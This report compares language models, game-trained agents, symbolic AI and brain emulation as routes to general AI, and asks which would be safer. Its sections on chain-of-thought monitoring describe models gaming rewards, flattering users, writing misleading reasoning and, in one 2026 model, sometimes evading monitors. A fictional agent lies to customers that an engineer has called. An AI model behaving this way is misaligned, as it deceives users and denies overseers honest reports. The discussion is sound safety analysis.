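# Alternative routes to advanced AI: what if agents, symbolic systems or brain emulations had come before language models?

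## What were the rival routes to powerful AI, and how can an unrealised one be judged?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system that can learn and carry out roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Researchers have tried several routes to it, each a family of methods for getting knowledge and skill into a machine. One of these routes led to language models, the most capable general-purpose systems of 2026. These are neural networks that companies first train to predict human text and then train further.

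Few people expected language models to come first. In the mid-1980s governments and companies were funding systems that reason by explicit rules. Around 2008 some futurists and philosophers thought computer copies of human brains had a better chance, and by 2016 leading laboratories were training agents in games. Success on any of these routes would have produced a different kind of machine, perhaps one that was easier to read or check, or one with stranger goals. Because no such machine was built, we can easily misjudge whether it would have been safer and not notice the mistake.

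### The four routes

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is a language model. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every fragment of a word) that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the word that came next would have received a higher probability. The penalty for each guess is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the right word, so the penalty is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. Nobody has to label the text, so the training data can include a large part of what people have written. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, 2021), and what the network has learned is spread across them in a form that no one designed.

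Game-trained agents learn from reward instead of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), a program observes its situation, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The usual goal is to maximise the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes early reward count more than late reward. DeepMind's MuZero (2019) mastered Go, chess, shogi and a set of Atari video games in this way, without being given the rules or any human games. MuZero's knowledge is also stored in the parameters of a neural network, but all of it comes from the consequences of the program's own moves, so such an agent can become superhuman at Go without any exposure to language or people.

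A symbolic system stores its knowledge as statements in a formal language and derives new ones by logical inference. From "every whale is a mammal" and "every mammal has a heart" it derives "every whale has a heart". The inference depends only on the form of the statements, so true premises never lead to a false conclusion. The best-known attempt at general knowledge of this kind is Cyc, a database of common sense that a person can open and read. When the economist Robin Hanson described it in *Economics of the singularity* (2008), an article for IEEE Spectrum, its builders had worked for 23 years and had entered millions of items, mostly by hand.

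Brain emulation copies a brain that has already learned, so engineers don't have to teach or train the program. As Hanson's IEEE Spectrum article describes it, they would scan a human brain finely enough to find the location and type of every part of every neuron. They would then model how each type of part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and connect the models to match the scan. If the scan and models were accurate enough, the program would behave as that brain would. The engineers would not need to understand the copied connections that hold its knowledge. Nobody has done this for a human being. Davy Deng, a doctoral student at MIT's McGovern Institute, thinks the most promising path starts from the nervous system of a small worm.

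Real systems mix these methods. Developers now routinely apply RL to language models after training them on text, and some researchers combine neural networks with symbolic checkers. The best way to classify a mixed system is by the source of most of its knowledge. A language model that has had a good deal of RL still counts as a language model, because most of its knowledge came from text.

### What informed people expected

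Around 1985 the symbolic route was the favourite. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation, a ten-year programme to build computers that could reason as well as calculate, according to *Computer Chronicles Revisited 24*, an account of a television interview from the period with Edward Feigenbaum. Feigenbaum was a leading American builder of expert systems, which are programs that store a specialist's knowledge as rules. In a 1983 book, he and the science writer Pamela McCorduck argued that this kind of knowledge engineering would dominate computing by the 1990s, and that the United States would be in deep trouble if it did not organise a response.

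By 2008 there was no agreed favourite, but emulation had serious backers. Hanson considered two other views: that human-level AI would follow soon after computers matched the brain's raw power, and that a store of knowledge like Cyc might grow until it could read and teach itself. He found both interesting but thought neither was likely to happen soon. He guessed that the best chance within a century was to copy the brain without trying to understand the mind. He argued for this on a podcast in January 2011, and his listeners were divided. The blog post *The Singularity and economic history* (2011) endorsed emulation as the most plausible near-term route because evolution had already done so much of the design work, but allowed that it might take much longer than fifty years. *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain* (2011), another post from January 2011, argued that there was no reason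 to think a working software copy of a brain would ever be possible.

Surveys from those years show a wide spread of opinion. At a 2009 conference on AGI, a strong majority of respondents favoured designs that integrate several approaches over any narrow technical approach, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*. For their *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), Sandberg and Bostrom asked participants at an Oxford conference what the first human-level machine would most likely resemble. Of the 32 who answered, 8 chose emulation, 12 a design substantially inspired by the brain and 12 something wholly artificial, which is not statistically distinguishable from an even split. The sample was small and self-selected, as Sandberg and Bostrom stressed.

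*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a larger poll from 2012 and 2013, with 170 replies from four groups. Respondents could tick every approach they thought might contribute most. Cognitive science led with 48%, followed by artificial neural networks with 40%, while emulation had 29% and logic-based systems 21%. Among respondents from two AGI conferences, 46% ticked emulation, but none of the 29 who replied from a list of the field's most cited authors did. So the enthusiasm for emulation around 2008 was real, but it came mainly from people who thought about the far future of AI, and much less from those who built AI systems. The 17 options included swarm intelligence and robotics but not reinforcement learning or language modelling. Müller and Bostrom did call the list an eclectic mix whose particular options mattered little, and "large-scale datasets",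 which 36% ticked, was a reasonable guess at what was coming.

By 2016, reinforcement learning (RL) had become the favoured approach at the leading laboratories. That year DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a champion at Go, and OpenAI released Universe, a large collection of games and other software for training agents. The laboratories planned to train agents from scratch in increasingly varied worlds until general intelligence emerged. That expectation lasted some years. In December 2019, a Future of Life Institute podcast with Jan Leike, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, still included a segment on whether deep RL could lead to AGI.

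Language models had begun to overtake it by then. Bommasani and colleagues date the shift to the end of 2018, when BERT appeared, a Google model that learned by filling in missing words. By their account, training networks on raw text was one specialism within language processing before 2019. Afterwards, nearly everyone in the field started from a model trained this way. GPT-3 came later, with more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, and could take on a new task from a description in plain words, which nobody had specifically trained it to do or anticipated.

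RL agents may still overtake language models as the main route to powerful AI. The essay *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* responds to well-known researchers who expect this to happen, with agents closer to MuZero than to language models. Its author agrees with that forecast but rejects the researchers' belief that they know how to make such agents safe.

Whether experts favoured or neglected a route is weak evidence about whether it could have worked. The favourite changed about once a decade, and the list that experts worked from in 2012 left out the next two leaders. The success of language models shows only that they reached powerful AI sooner than their rivals under the conditions that held.

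### How to judge a history that did not happen

Anyone who claims that symbolic AI would have been safer is comparing the real world with an imagined one, and can put almost anything into the imagined one. The best way to limit this freedom is to change as little of real history as possible. For game-trained agents the change can be small. The laboratories, chips and researchers of 2016 stay the same, but large text predictors disappoint the people who try them for some years. For symbolic AI, history has to change much earlier, in the 1980s, and a great deal else would then have gone differently. Brain emulation needs scanning instruments and models of neurons that nobody had. Conclusions about symbolic AI and emulation therefore deserve less confidence, whatever the merits of those routes.

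The effects of a small change to history also have to last. From about 2017, any world close to ours has the internet's text, fast chips and the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, which came out of machine translation research. Somebody there would probably train a large text predictor before long. It is therefore much easier to argue that another route could have preceded language models than that it could have replaced them, and a two-year lead might have made little difference to how safe the outcome was.

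It also helps to separate the features of a method from the circumstances of its development. An RL agent gets its goals through a reward whoever trains it, so that is a feature of RL. Who builds the system, how secret the project is and how much idle hardware exists when it succeeds are circumstances. They matter a great deal for safety, but they could have accompanied almost any method. If the Fifth Generation project had produced a thinking machine, a Japanese ministry would have controlled it, but not because the machine was based on logic. People at the time could not foresee such circumstances. When Sandberg and Bostrom asked who would build the first human-level machine, they found no statistically significant difference between the chances that respondents gave to industry, academia and the military.

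David Manheim's "counterfactual quiet AGI timeline", a short piece of speculative fiction, changes the history around AI but still has language models come first. Manheim removes the people who first warned of dangers from AGI and, with them, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Transformers still appear, because translation needs them. The first very large language models arrive in 2021 as an unadvertised product of cloud companies, called "Language Parroting Systems". Few firms pay for training on human preferences, since it is expensive and nobody is asking for it. Accidents follow, including one in which a telecoms company's customer-service agent, scored on tickets closed per minute, learns to tell customers that an engineer has already called. The industry responds with monitoring dashboards. Large-scale investment starts years later than it did in reality but then proceeds faster, and by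 2028 people are handing over control of infrastructure to systems that no one has thought of as having goals.

Manheim acknowledges that none of this is evidence. The story is still useful because it separates next-word prediction from the further training that particular companies chose to pay for. Some of the good behaviour of today's language models comes from that training, so next-word prediction cannot take all the credit. But the story also breaks the rule of small changes. To let the late boom run fast, Manheim has regulators and a pandemic spread advanced chipmaking technology to many firms. This second change has no clear link to the first, and a reader cannot tell how much of the bad ending is due to it. One reader of the piece expected the same removal of people to leave the world of 2025 much as it was, with progress perhaps six months to a year behind.

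The larger gap for this report is that every system in the quiet timeline is a language model. The story therefore can't show whether an agent trained on games, or a copied brain, would have had different goals or been easier to inspect. That question needs the opposite exercise, in which we change the method and keep the institutions as constant as possible.

Such a comparison has to be made at equal capability, not at equal dates. A game-playing program of 2016 was harmless mostly because it could do so little, so comparing it with a language model of 2026 would wrongly attribute that harmlessness to RL. A workable standard is the definition Müller and Bostrom gave their respondents, a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The match will never be exact, because an emulation would have a human's mix of strengths and failings, whereas a designed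 system might far exceed people in mathematics and still struggle with a job that any competent clerk can do. "Equal capability" therefore means a broad range, and some differences between routes will depend on which abilities arrive first.

### Five properties to compare

Legibility is how well people can read, from a system's internals or its written reasoning, what it will do and why. For neural networks, much of the work on legibility is called mechanistic interpretability, which *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) defines as building tools that turn a model's parameters into human concepts describing its beliefs and reasoning. Legibility comes in degrees and depends on the reader. Someone may understand each rule in a million lines of tidy rules and still be unable to tell what the whole system will do.

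Verifiability is whether someone can prove or mechanically check a stated property of a system, for example that a controller never opens two valves at once. A system can be verifiable without being legible, and vice versa. An engineer may prove a bound on the output of a network that nobody understands, or follow a program's reasoning easily and still be unable to prove anything about its next step. Legibility has also received much more research at the large AI companies. Among 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, Delaney and colleagues counted 19 on mechanistic interpretability and 2 on safety by design, the category that includes formal proofs. This is probably partly because those companies build language models, and it is hard even to state in a formal language what a language model should never do.

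The source of a system's goals is the process that gave it those goals. It may be a reward that a programmer wrote, the imitation of human authors, a goal written as a formal statement, or the childhood of the person whose brain was emulated. Knowing the source gives some idea of how the goals are likely to go wrong.

Knowledge of human values is a separate matter, meaning how much a system knows about what people want, permit and find monstrous, whether or not it cares. A system can have this knowledge and still act against those values, as a fraudster does. But a system without it cannot safely follow even a well-meant instruction, because it cannot infer what the speaker left unsaid.

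The last property, computing power per running copy, is the least often discussed, and it is separate from the cost of building the system. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson supposes that the first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy of it only millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. The number of copies that existing hardware can run when the system first works determines whether the world starts with one new mind or a whole workforce, and how long people have to study the system before it is everywhere.

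## What safety properties did language models turn out to have?

The argument that language models are a comparatively safe route to AGI developed in 2023, in the months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its proponents reasoned that language models imitate people, so little in their training pushes them beyond human ability. They also argued that the models learn human concepts along with human language, and that systems built from them do much of their reasoning in sentences anyone can read. Developers have since come to rely on reinforcement learning to make the models better at solving problems, and how much of the 2023 argument still holds depends mostly on how that training has changed them.

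### Imitating people

In *Language Models are a Potentially Safe Path to Human-Level AGI*, Nadav Brandes (2023) compared two ways of teaching a computer to play chess. A program that learns to predict human players' moves ends up weaker than one trained with RL to win. DeepMind's AlphaZero was trained to win, and human-level play was not a special point in its progress. Brandes thought that training a language model on text was like training a chess program on records of human games. A model gains nothing in training by learning a fact that nobody has ever known and that has no bearing on how people think. He expected systems built from language models to think in ways that people would find familiar, though they might outdo people in speed and knowledge.

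Brandes conceded that models can exceed human level despite this pull towards it, because predicting a text can take more skill than writing it. A chemist reporting an experiment only has to copy the outcome from a notebook, but a model that has seen the first half of the report must guess the outcome, and it will guess better if it understands the chemistry better than the chemist did. Still, training a model to predict text doesn't reward it for a plan that no person would have written down, whereas training it on a game rewards any move that wins.

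Brandes argued similarly about agency. By his definition, a question-answering system is an agent if it makes a plan to produce a good answer, such as a series of web searches, and carries it out. A system that just computes an answer is not an agent, even if it can imitate an ambitious schemer perfectly. Suppose two models give equally good answers, but one can also plant phrases that let it resume a private plan later. Training on prediction gives the planner no advantage, so he saw nothing that would produce it.

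Critics of this kind of argument replied that the danger depends on what a network computes. Next-word prediction can be set up as a game in which the moves are words and correct guesses are rewarded, and a network might predict text well by planning, even in dangerous ways. The critics are right that being a language model doesn't guarantee that a network is safe. But Brandes was making a claim about which computations training is likely to produce. When a model learns from existing text, its guesses don't change what comes next in that text, so training doesn't reward it for planning ahead. That is a fair reason to expect less, though not zero, scheming from a pure predictor than from a system whose training rewards results.

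Developers nevertheless turned language models into agents by deliberately building structures around them, and a later reviewer of Brandes's post called it valuable but "somewhat incorrect" for this reason. Brandes had seen this beginning with Auto-GPT, a program that makes a language model prompt itself repeatedly in pursuit of a goal. He approved of such chains as long as the model inside remained a pure predictor. He also told a commenter that his main point was that staying with pure language models might be the safest way forward now that they exist, rather than that their invention had been good luck. His argument therefore only indirectly supports the view that history took the safer route.

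### Agents that keep their plans in English

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023), in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, made agents central to the case. The two philosophers use "language agent" to mean a program that repeatedly calls a language model and stores its beliefs, desires, plans and observations in files of ordinary English. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant starts with a written backstory that gives an occupation, relationships and goals. The program records whatever the inhabitant observes as sentences in a "memory stream". It uses the model, a version of GPT-3.5, to score the memories for importance, pick those relevant at the moment and draw general conclusions from them. The model then writes a plan for the day and revises it as things happen. One inhabitant, Sam Moore, woke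 up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day canvassing. By the end of the day, the whole town was talking about his chances. Anyone who read his files that morning could have predicted that he would campaign.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents avoid two well-known failures of reinforcement learning. In reward misspecification, a system can earn the reward without doing what its designers wanted. Researchers tried to teach an agent to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside, and the agent learned to flip the red brick over. In goal misgeneralisation, a system competently pursues the wrong goal once its circumstances change. An agent that learned to open chests where keys were scarce kept collecting keys when it had far more keys than chests. A language agent can take its instructions in English,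 and its model has been trained on enough text to distinguish stacking a brick from flipping it and to infer that extra keys are useless once every chest can be opened.

This grasp of human concepts is the part of the 2023 case that has held up best, though it does not guarantee good behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to give helpful answers, explained to a user how to steal without getting caught. They also cite a finding that models trained on human ratings tend to tell users what they want to hear. In both cases, training had rewarded something close to good behaviour but not identical to it, and the models learned what was rewarded. Neither failure seems to come from ignorance of what people value.

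Readers also questioned whether English in a file means what it appears to mean. One commenter imagined a program that stores every task as its opposite and reverses it before acting. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answered that anyone who knows the program can work out the translation. That is a good answer for the outer program, which is short and human-written, but it does not cover the network that composes the plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the network is mostly unreadable, and compare it with the neurons of a person whose reasons we can still understand.

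Paul Christiano reached a similar view in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), while considering whether a team that tests models for dangerous abilities should publish what it learns. An agent like Auto-GPT pursues a goal through individual steps that a person would rate highly. The model therefore applies its idea of what people would accept at every step, and nobody has to turn the goal into a measurable quantity that the system could game. Christiano added that if the readable structure around the model contributes more, the model can be weaker for the same overall ability. He thought a weaker model was less likely to be deceptively aligned, which means behaving well in training while concealing other aims.

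Christiano was nonetheless ambivalent about the net effect of speeding up work on agents, and he strongly discouraged anyone from doing that work as a way of improving safety. He guessed that speeding up AI by a day now, through improvements to agents, would slow it by about half a day later, because someone would already have made the easy improvements. He also guessed that, for technical safety work, a day with very powerful AI is worth about two days now. On those figures, the half day gained later would make up for the day lost now.

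The main disagreement in the comments was about how companies would build agents. One commenter said that splitting a task into readable parts hardly improved performance on anything, and expected developers to train agents end to end, by RL in complicated environments, so that more of the planning would happen inside the network. Christiano replied by offering to bet that the gap between a model's snap judgements and its answers after written reasoning would widen, and guessed that end-to-end training would make only a marginal difference. Both were partly right, since written reasoning did become central to the strongest models, but through training that rewarded correct results.

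### How much safer? A worked example

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini tried to quantify the benefit. They began with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 estimates, which break the risk of losing control of AGI into steps. Each probability in the table assumes that AGI exists and that the steps above it have happened.

| Step | Carlsmith | Large cuts | Modest cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AGI is much harder to build than equally able AGI that may seek power | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
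| Some systems meet inputs that lead them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| The power-seeking grows until humanity is permanently disempowered | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four together | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

They argue that language agents reduce the first and third probabilities "very substantially" and the second "moderately". If "very substantially" means tenfold and "moderately" means by half, the risk falls about 200-fold. If they mean by half and by a quarter, it falls about fivefold. Their overall estimate, a reduction of roughly ten times, lies between these results but isn't derived from either. Nobody measured the inputs to these calculations, which only illustrate what the wording could imply.

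The calculation also depends heavily on the assumption that an agent's written goals and plans control what it does. The first probability falls because people can state an agent's goals in English, and the third falls because they can read its plans in English. If the assumption is false, neither reduction holds. Suppose there is a probability q that the AGI systems that matter are language agents whose written goals and plans control them, and that otherwise Carlsmith's figure stands. Even with the larger cuts, the risk is then about 0.05% × q + 9.9% × (1 − q). At q = 0.5 the risk is about 5%, half of Carlsmith's estimate. For a tenfold reduction, q has to be about 0.9.

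Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini gave reasons for confidence, several of which have since weakened. They assumed that nobody would tell the model that its answers were steering an agent, so it would have no incentive to mislead. Commenters doubted that a capable model would need to be told, because it could infer this from a prompt full of earlier attempts and the reasons they failed. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also thought the safest course might be to keep a model of about GPT-4's ability and give it better memory and tools. Developers improved the tools but also kept training stronger models.

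Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also responded to evidence that written reasoning can mislead. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues put hints towards a particular answer into their questions and found that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes argued for that answer without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that an agent would not receive such loaded prompts, and that they had tried the experiment on GPT-4 and seen no effect. The first reply has not held up well, because agents now read web pages and messages written by strangers, some of whom plant instructions in them.

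Their figures exclude deliberate misuse. One critic, Yum, objected that an AI that is easier to align is also easier for malicious people to use, so aligning AI might make the world less safe on balance. Kirk-Giannini shares many of Yum's concerns but answers that the original claim was only about humans losing control of an AGI.

### When training rewards results

By the end of 2024, Brandes thought developers were giving up the advantages he had described. *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* (2024) responded to reports that RL had played a key part in training OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. Brandes accepted RL from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to make a model more helpful and better behaved, because it adds little ability. He objected to what he called open-ended RL, which rewards a model for solving hard problems. He argued that this training favours planning ahead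 and that nothing about it limits a model to human ability. It also reinforces any written reasoning that leads to a right answer, whether or not that reasoning accurately describes how the model got there.

One commenter disagreed, arguing that written reasoning gets more ability out of the same network, so less of the thinking is hidden at any given level of ability. Another replied that the words are more like a projection of the reasoning, which remains as hidden as ever. He gave the example of a model that researchers had trained towards bad behaviour, which wrote bogus justifications in its chain of thought and then behaved badly.

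Part of this dispute was about what to compare. The first commenter accepted that adding RL to a particular network probably makes it riskier. But among systems of equal ability, he preferred a weak network that reasons at length in words to a strong one that reasons silently. Brandes rejected the comparison because his first priority was to keep AI below a dangerous level of ability, and RL makes it easier to exceed that level. The commenter's comparison is the right one for judging rival routes, while Brandes's objection matters more to a company deciding what to train next.

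### Whether written reasoning can be trusted

In July 2025, 41 researchers from the leading AI companies, universities and safety organisations explained why we should expect a model's written reasoning to be informative (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*). Their explanation is that a Transformer passes information upwards through a fixed number of layers to produce each word, so a result from the upper layers can reach the lower ones again only if the model writes it down and reads it back. A chain of reasoning with more successive steps than the layers can carry out therefore has to go through the text, which acts as the model's working memory. People can usually follow the text because the model first learned to use words from human writing.

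A model has to think in writing on hard tasks, but on easier ones it may do so out of habit, which Korbak and colleagues expect to be much less dependable. They cite cases in which models exploited flaws in a reward and wrote "Let's hack" in their reasoning, which an automated monitor can easily catch. Such cases also count against Christiano's impression in 2023 that agents might reach human-level usefulness before any serious gaming of rewards appeared, although he had in mind agents without much end-to-end training. Even on hard tasks, a monitor may see only the harmless part of the reasoning, and some serious harms may require little reasoning.

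Korbak and colleagues also warned that developers could easily lose this advantage. RL that rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep a model's reasoning in clear English. If developers instead reward reasoning that looks good, it may no longer reflect how the model reaches its answers. Even training that scores only the final answers can affect the reasoning, because the same parameters produce both. A new architecture could also let a model reason at length without words.

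The paper by Korbak and colleagues argues a position and reports no measurements. The usual experiments test faithfulness, meaning how far the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. In one design, researchers alter part of a model's reasoning and check whether the answer changes. If it rarely does, the model probably didn't use the written reasoning to reach its answer. Korbak and colleagues point out that such tests mostly use simple questions, which a model could answer without writing anything. A poor score on them is a bad sign for monitoring that relies on a model's habit of writing out its reasoning, but it is weak evidence about tasks the model can't do without writing.

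Later work addressed the needs of monitors more directly. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model grade whether a reader can follow the reasoning and whether it covers the steps that lead to the answer. Developers can easily repeat this test on every new model, but it cannot show that the network used the reasoning it wrote, even when that reasoning is clear and complete. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes what a developer would need for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. One requirement is evidence that the model cannot cause a catastrophe without writing its reasoning down, and the roadmap calls for significant advances before such arguments become robust.

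In March 2026 the evidence on safety looked fairly good. OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models, including GPT-5.2 Thinking, on more than 13,000 tasks with instructions about the form of the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the models failed badly at following these instructions. A model that cannot shape its reasoning on request probably cannot disguise it well either.

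That reassurance lasted about six months, until OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that monitors can learn less from Astra's chain of thought than from that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Forkast, a trade publication, reports control scores of 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the system card, OpenAI's technical report on the model, calls the fall in monitorability a "substantial decrease". According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the card, OpenAI tested the model under ordinary conditions and under conditions that pushed it to avoid detection. Under pressure, Astra could sometimes evade the monitors.

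OpenAI thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. If so, the theory that Korbak and colleagues proposed still holds where it matters most, on tasks too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol, and that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because OpenAI's internal monitoring covers chains of thought as well as actions. If the flags depended partly on written reasoning, a model that reveals less in its reasoning would draw fewer flags even if it behaved no better. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its reasoning.

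Nobody outside OpenAI can say with confidence why the reasoning became less informative. Possible causes include more RL and a change of architecture. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra as using looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times before producing a word. Looping lets a model take more reasoning steps without writing them down, so fewer tasks require it to write out its reasoning. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody could follow how their models reason. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable.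 Both men were among the 41 authors who had called this safeguard fragile the year before.

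## Could agents trained in games have reached general intelligence first?

Developers trained language models on text first and taught them to pursue results afterwards. In the 2010s, researchers working on game-playing agents trained them to pursue results from the start, hoping that practice on a wide enough range of games and simulated worlds would produce general ability.

OpenAI built its Universe platform to train a single agent that could use its experience to "quickly master unfamiliar, difficult environments", a goal quoted in IT Pro's *OpenAI teaches artificial intelligence with Universe software*. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), explained that an agent saw the pixels on a screen and worked a virtual keyboard and mouse, so in principle it could practise anything a person can do on a computer. MIT Technology Review's *New Tool Lets AI Learn to Do Almost Anything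 on a Computer* (2016) reported that the platform would include more than a thousand games, along with web browsers and other desktop programs. In *Issue 19* of his newsletter Import AI, Jack Clark (2016) took the effort he and his OpenAI colleagues had put into Universe as a sign that competition in AI had moved from fixed datasets to environments and computing power. Over the next few years, however, a fixed dataset, the text of the internet, turned out to matter more.

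### Self-play and growing difficulty

Self-play lets an agent learn a competitive game without a human teacher. The agent starts with random parameters and plays against a copy of itself. After each game, the learning algorithm makes the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The improved agent then plays a copy of itself, and the cycle repeats millions of times. Because the opponent is always about as good as the learner, the learner wins about half its games at every stage. A beginner who played only grandmasters would lose every time and have no way to tell good moves from bad ones. Developers often include older versions of the agent as opponents too. OpenAI Five, an agent for the team game Dota 2, played its latest version in 80% of training games and earlier versions in the rest, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and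 colleagues, 2019).

Competition can also teach agents skills that nobody planned. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated yard with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned +1 at each step when all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. Neither team earned anything for touching an object. After about 25 million rounds, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After 75 million more, the seekers were using ramps to climb in. Another 10 million rounds later, the hiders had learned to lock the ramps in place at the edge of the yard before the seekers could move.

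Baker and colleagues thought that would be the last stage. But by 380 million rounds, the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride it across the yard. This worked because the simulator let agents move while standing on something they were holding. The hiders then learned to lock every box.

When an agent has no opponent, software can pick tasks of the right difficulty for it. DeepMind's XLand is a 3D playground that generates its own landscapes and goals, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) filtered these tasks by trying each one ten times with the agent and ten times with a control that acted at random. They kept a task only if the control did badly on it and the agent reliably beat the control but seldom scored highly. As the agent improved,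 harder tasks replaced easier ones. Without this filter and a second aid to exploration, agents starting from scratch learned nothing useful.

### From Atari to XLand

DeepMind's DQN (2013) learned Atari games from the screen and the score, and reached superhuman play in some of them. AlphaGo began by imitating human games and then improved through self-play. AlphaZero used no human games, and its only reward was +1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end of the game. The same method worked for Go, chess and shogi, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so what AlphaZero learned about Go didn't help it play chess.

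Dota 2 was a much harder test, because players see only part of the map and a match lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five trained for ten months and used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computing, or roughly 7 × 10²² operations. In April 2019 it beat the world champions 2–0, and it then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, including many that the human teams abandoned. It could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and relied on hand-written scripts to buy items. Whenever the game's makers changed the rules, OpenAI had to adapt the network and train it further. At about the same time, DeepMind trained a league of agents against one another to produce AlphaStar, which reached professional level at StarCraft II. AlphaStar also trained on records of human games, so it did not learn purely from its own experience.

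These agents were specialists. DeepMind designed XLand to train agents with broader abilities. After training on 700,000 different games, the final agent earned reward at least once in every test task that a person could have solved. That was a low standard, but some of the behaviour was impressive. In one test the agent had to reach a higher floor with no ramp, a situation that could not occur in training. It threw objects about until a slab came to rest against the ledge, froze the slab in place with a gadget, and walked up it.

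AdA, the successor to that agent, came closest to what the programme had promised. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) added hidden rules to XLand that could make two objects vanish or turn into something else when they met. This gave more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. AdA got several attempts at each task and remembered the earlier ones. On 30 new tasks the team had written by hand, it improved between attempts about as quickly as human players did, without any change to its parameters. The players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. AdA's performance also rose steadily with network size and the number of training tasks, much as it does for language models.

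AdA's failures show how much its ability depended on its training. It could not solve a task that required pushing one object with another, though people could, and the team noted that such situations are extremely rare in XLand. Every test of AdA and its predecessor took place in a world of simple coloured shapes, and neither agent could have read everyday written instructions.

The timing also counts against games having come first. AdA appeared in 2023, more than two years after GPT-3, and it used a Transformer, as language models do. The Adaptive Agents Team found that an ordinary recurrent network, the older kind of memory, could not adapt to their tasks, although adding the Transformer's attention mechanism closed most of the gap with the Transformer. Anyone with the tools to build AdA would therefore have had most of what they needed to build GPT-3.

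### Is reward enough?

Four DeepMind researchers made the boldest theoretical case for this route in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021). They proposed that we can understand every ability we associate with intelligence as a means of maximising reward. For example, a squirrel that maximises its food has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals who might steal them. They thought almost any reward could give rise to such abilities in a rich enough world. An agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might eventually need to understand tides, persuade people to help and set up a company. They therefore conjectured that a powerful RL agent in a complex environment would in practice become generally intelligent.

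Herbert Roitblat objected, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), that the thesis was too vague to mean much and rested on assertion instead of evidence. The thesis is hard to test, because if an agent fails to become intelligent, a defender can always say that its world was too simple or its learning algorithm too weak. A published reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, disputed the assumption that a single number can serve as the reward. Silver and colleagues had already argued that one number can represent a weighted mixture of several aims. That is true, but somebody has to choose the weights, and a fixed set may suit some situations badly.

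Silver and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee how much experience an agent would need, and this limit is more important for the history of AI. Evolution is the best evidence that competition and selection can produce general intelligence without written text to learn from, but it had the whole physical world and an enormous amount of time. Their examples also assume a world where earning reward requires the abilities they want to explain. The pebble collector learns to persuade people because there are people on the beach. In XLand, an agent can earn every available reward without learning a word, so even if reward is enough to produce general intelligence in the human world, it may not have been enough in games.

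### What games could not supply

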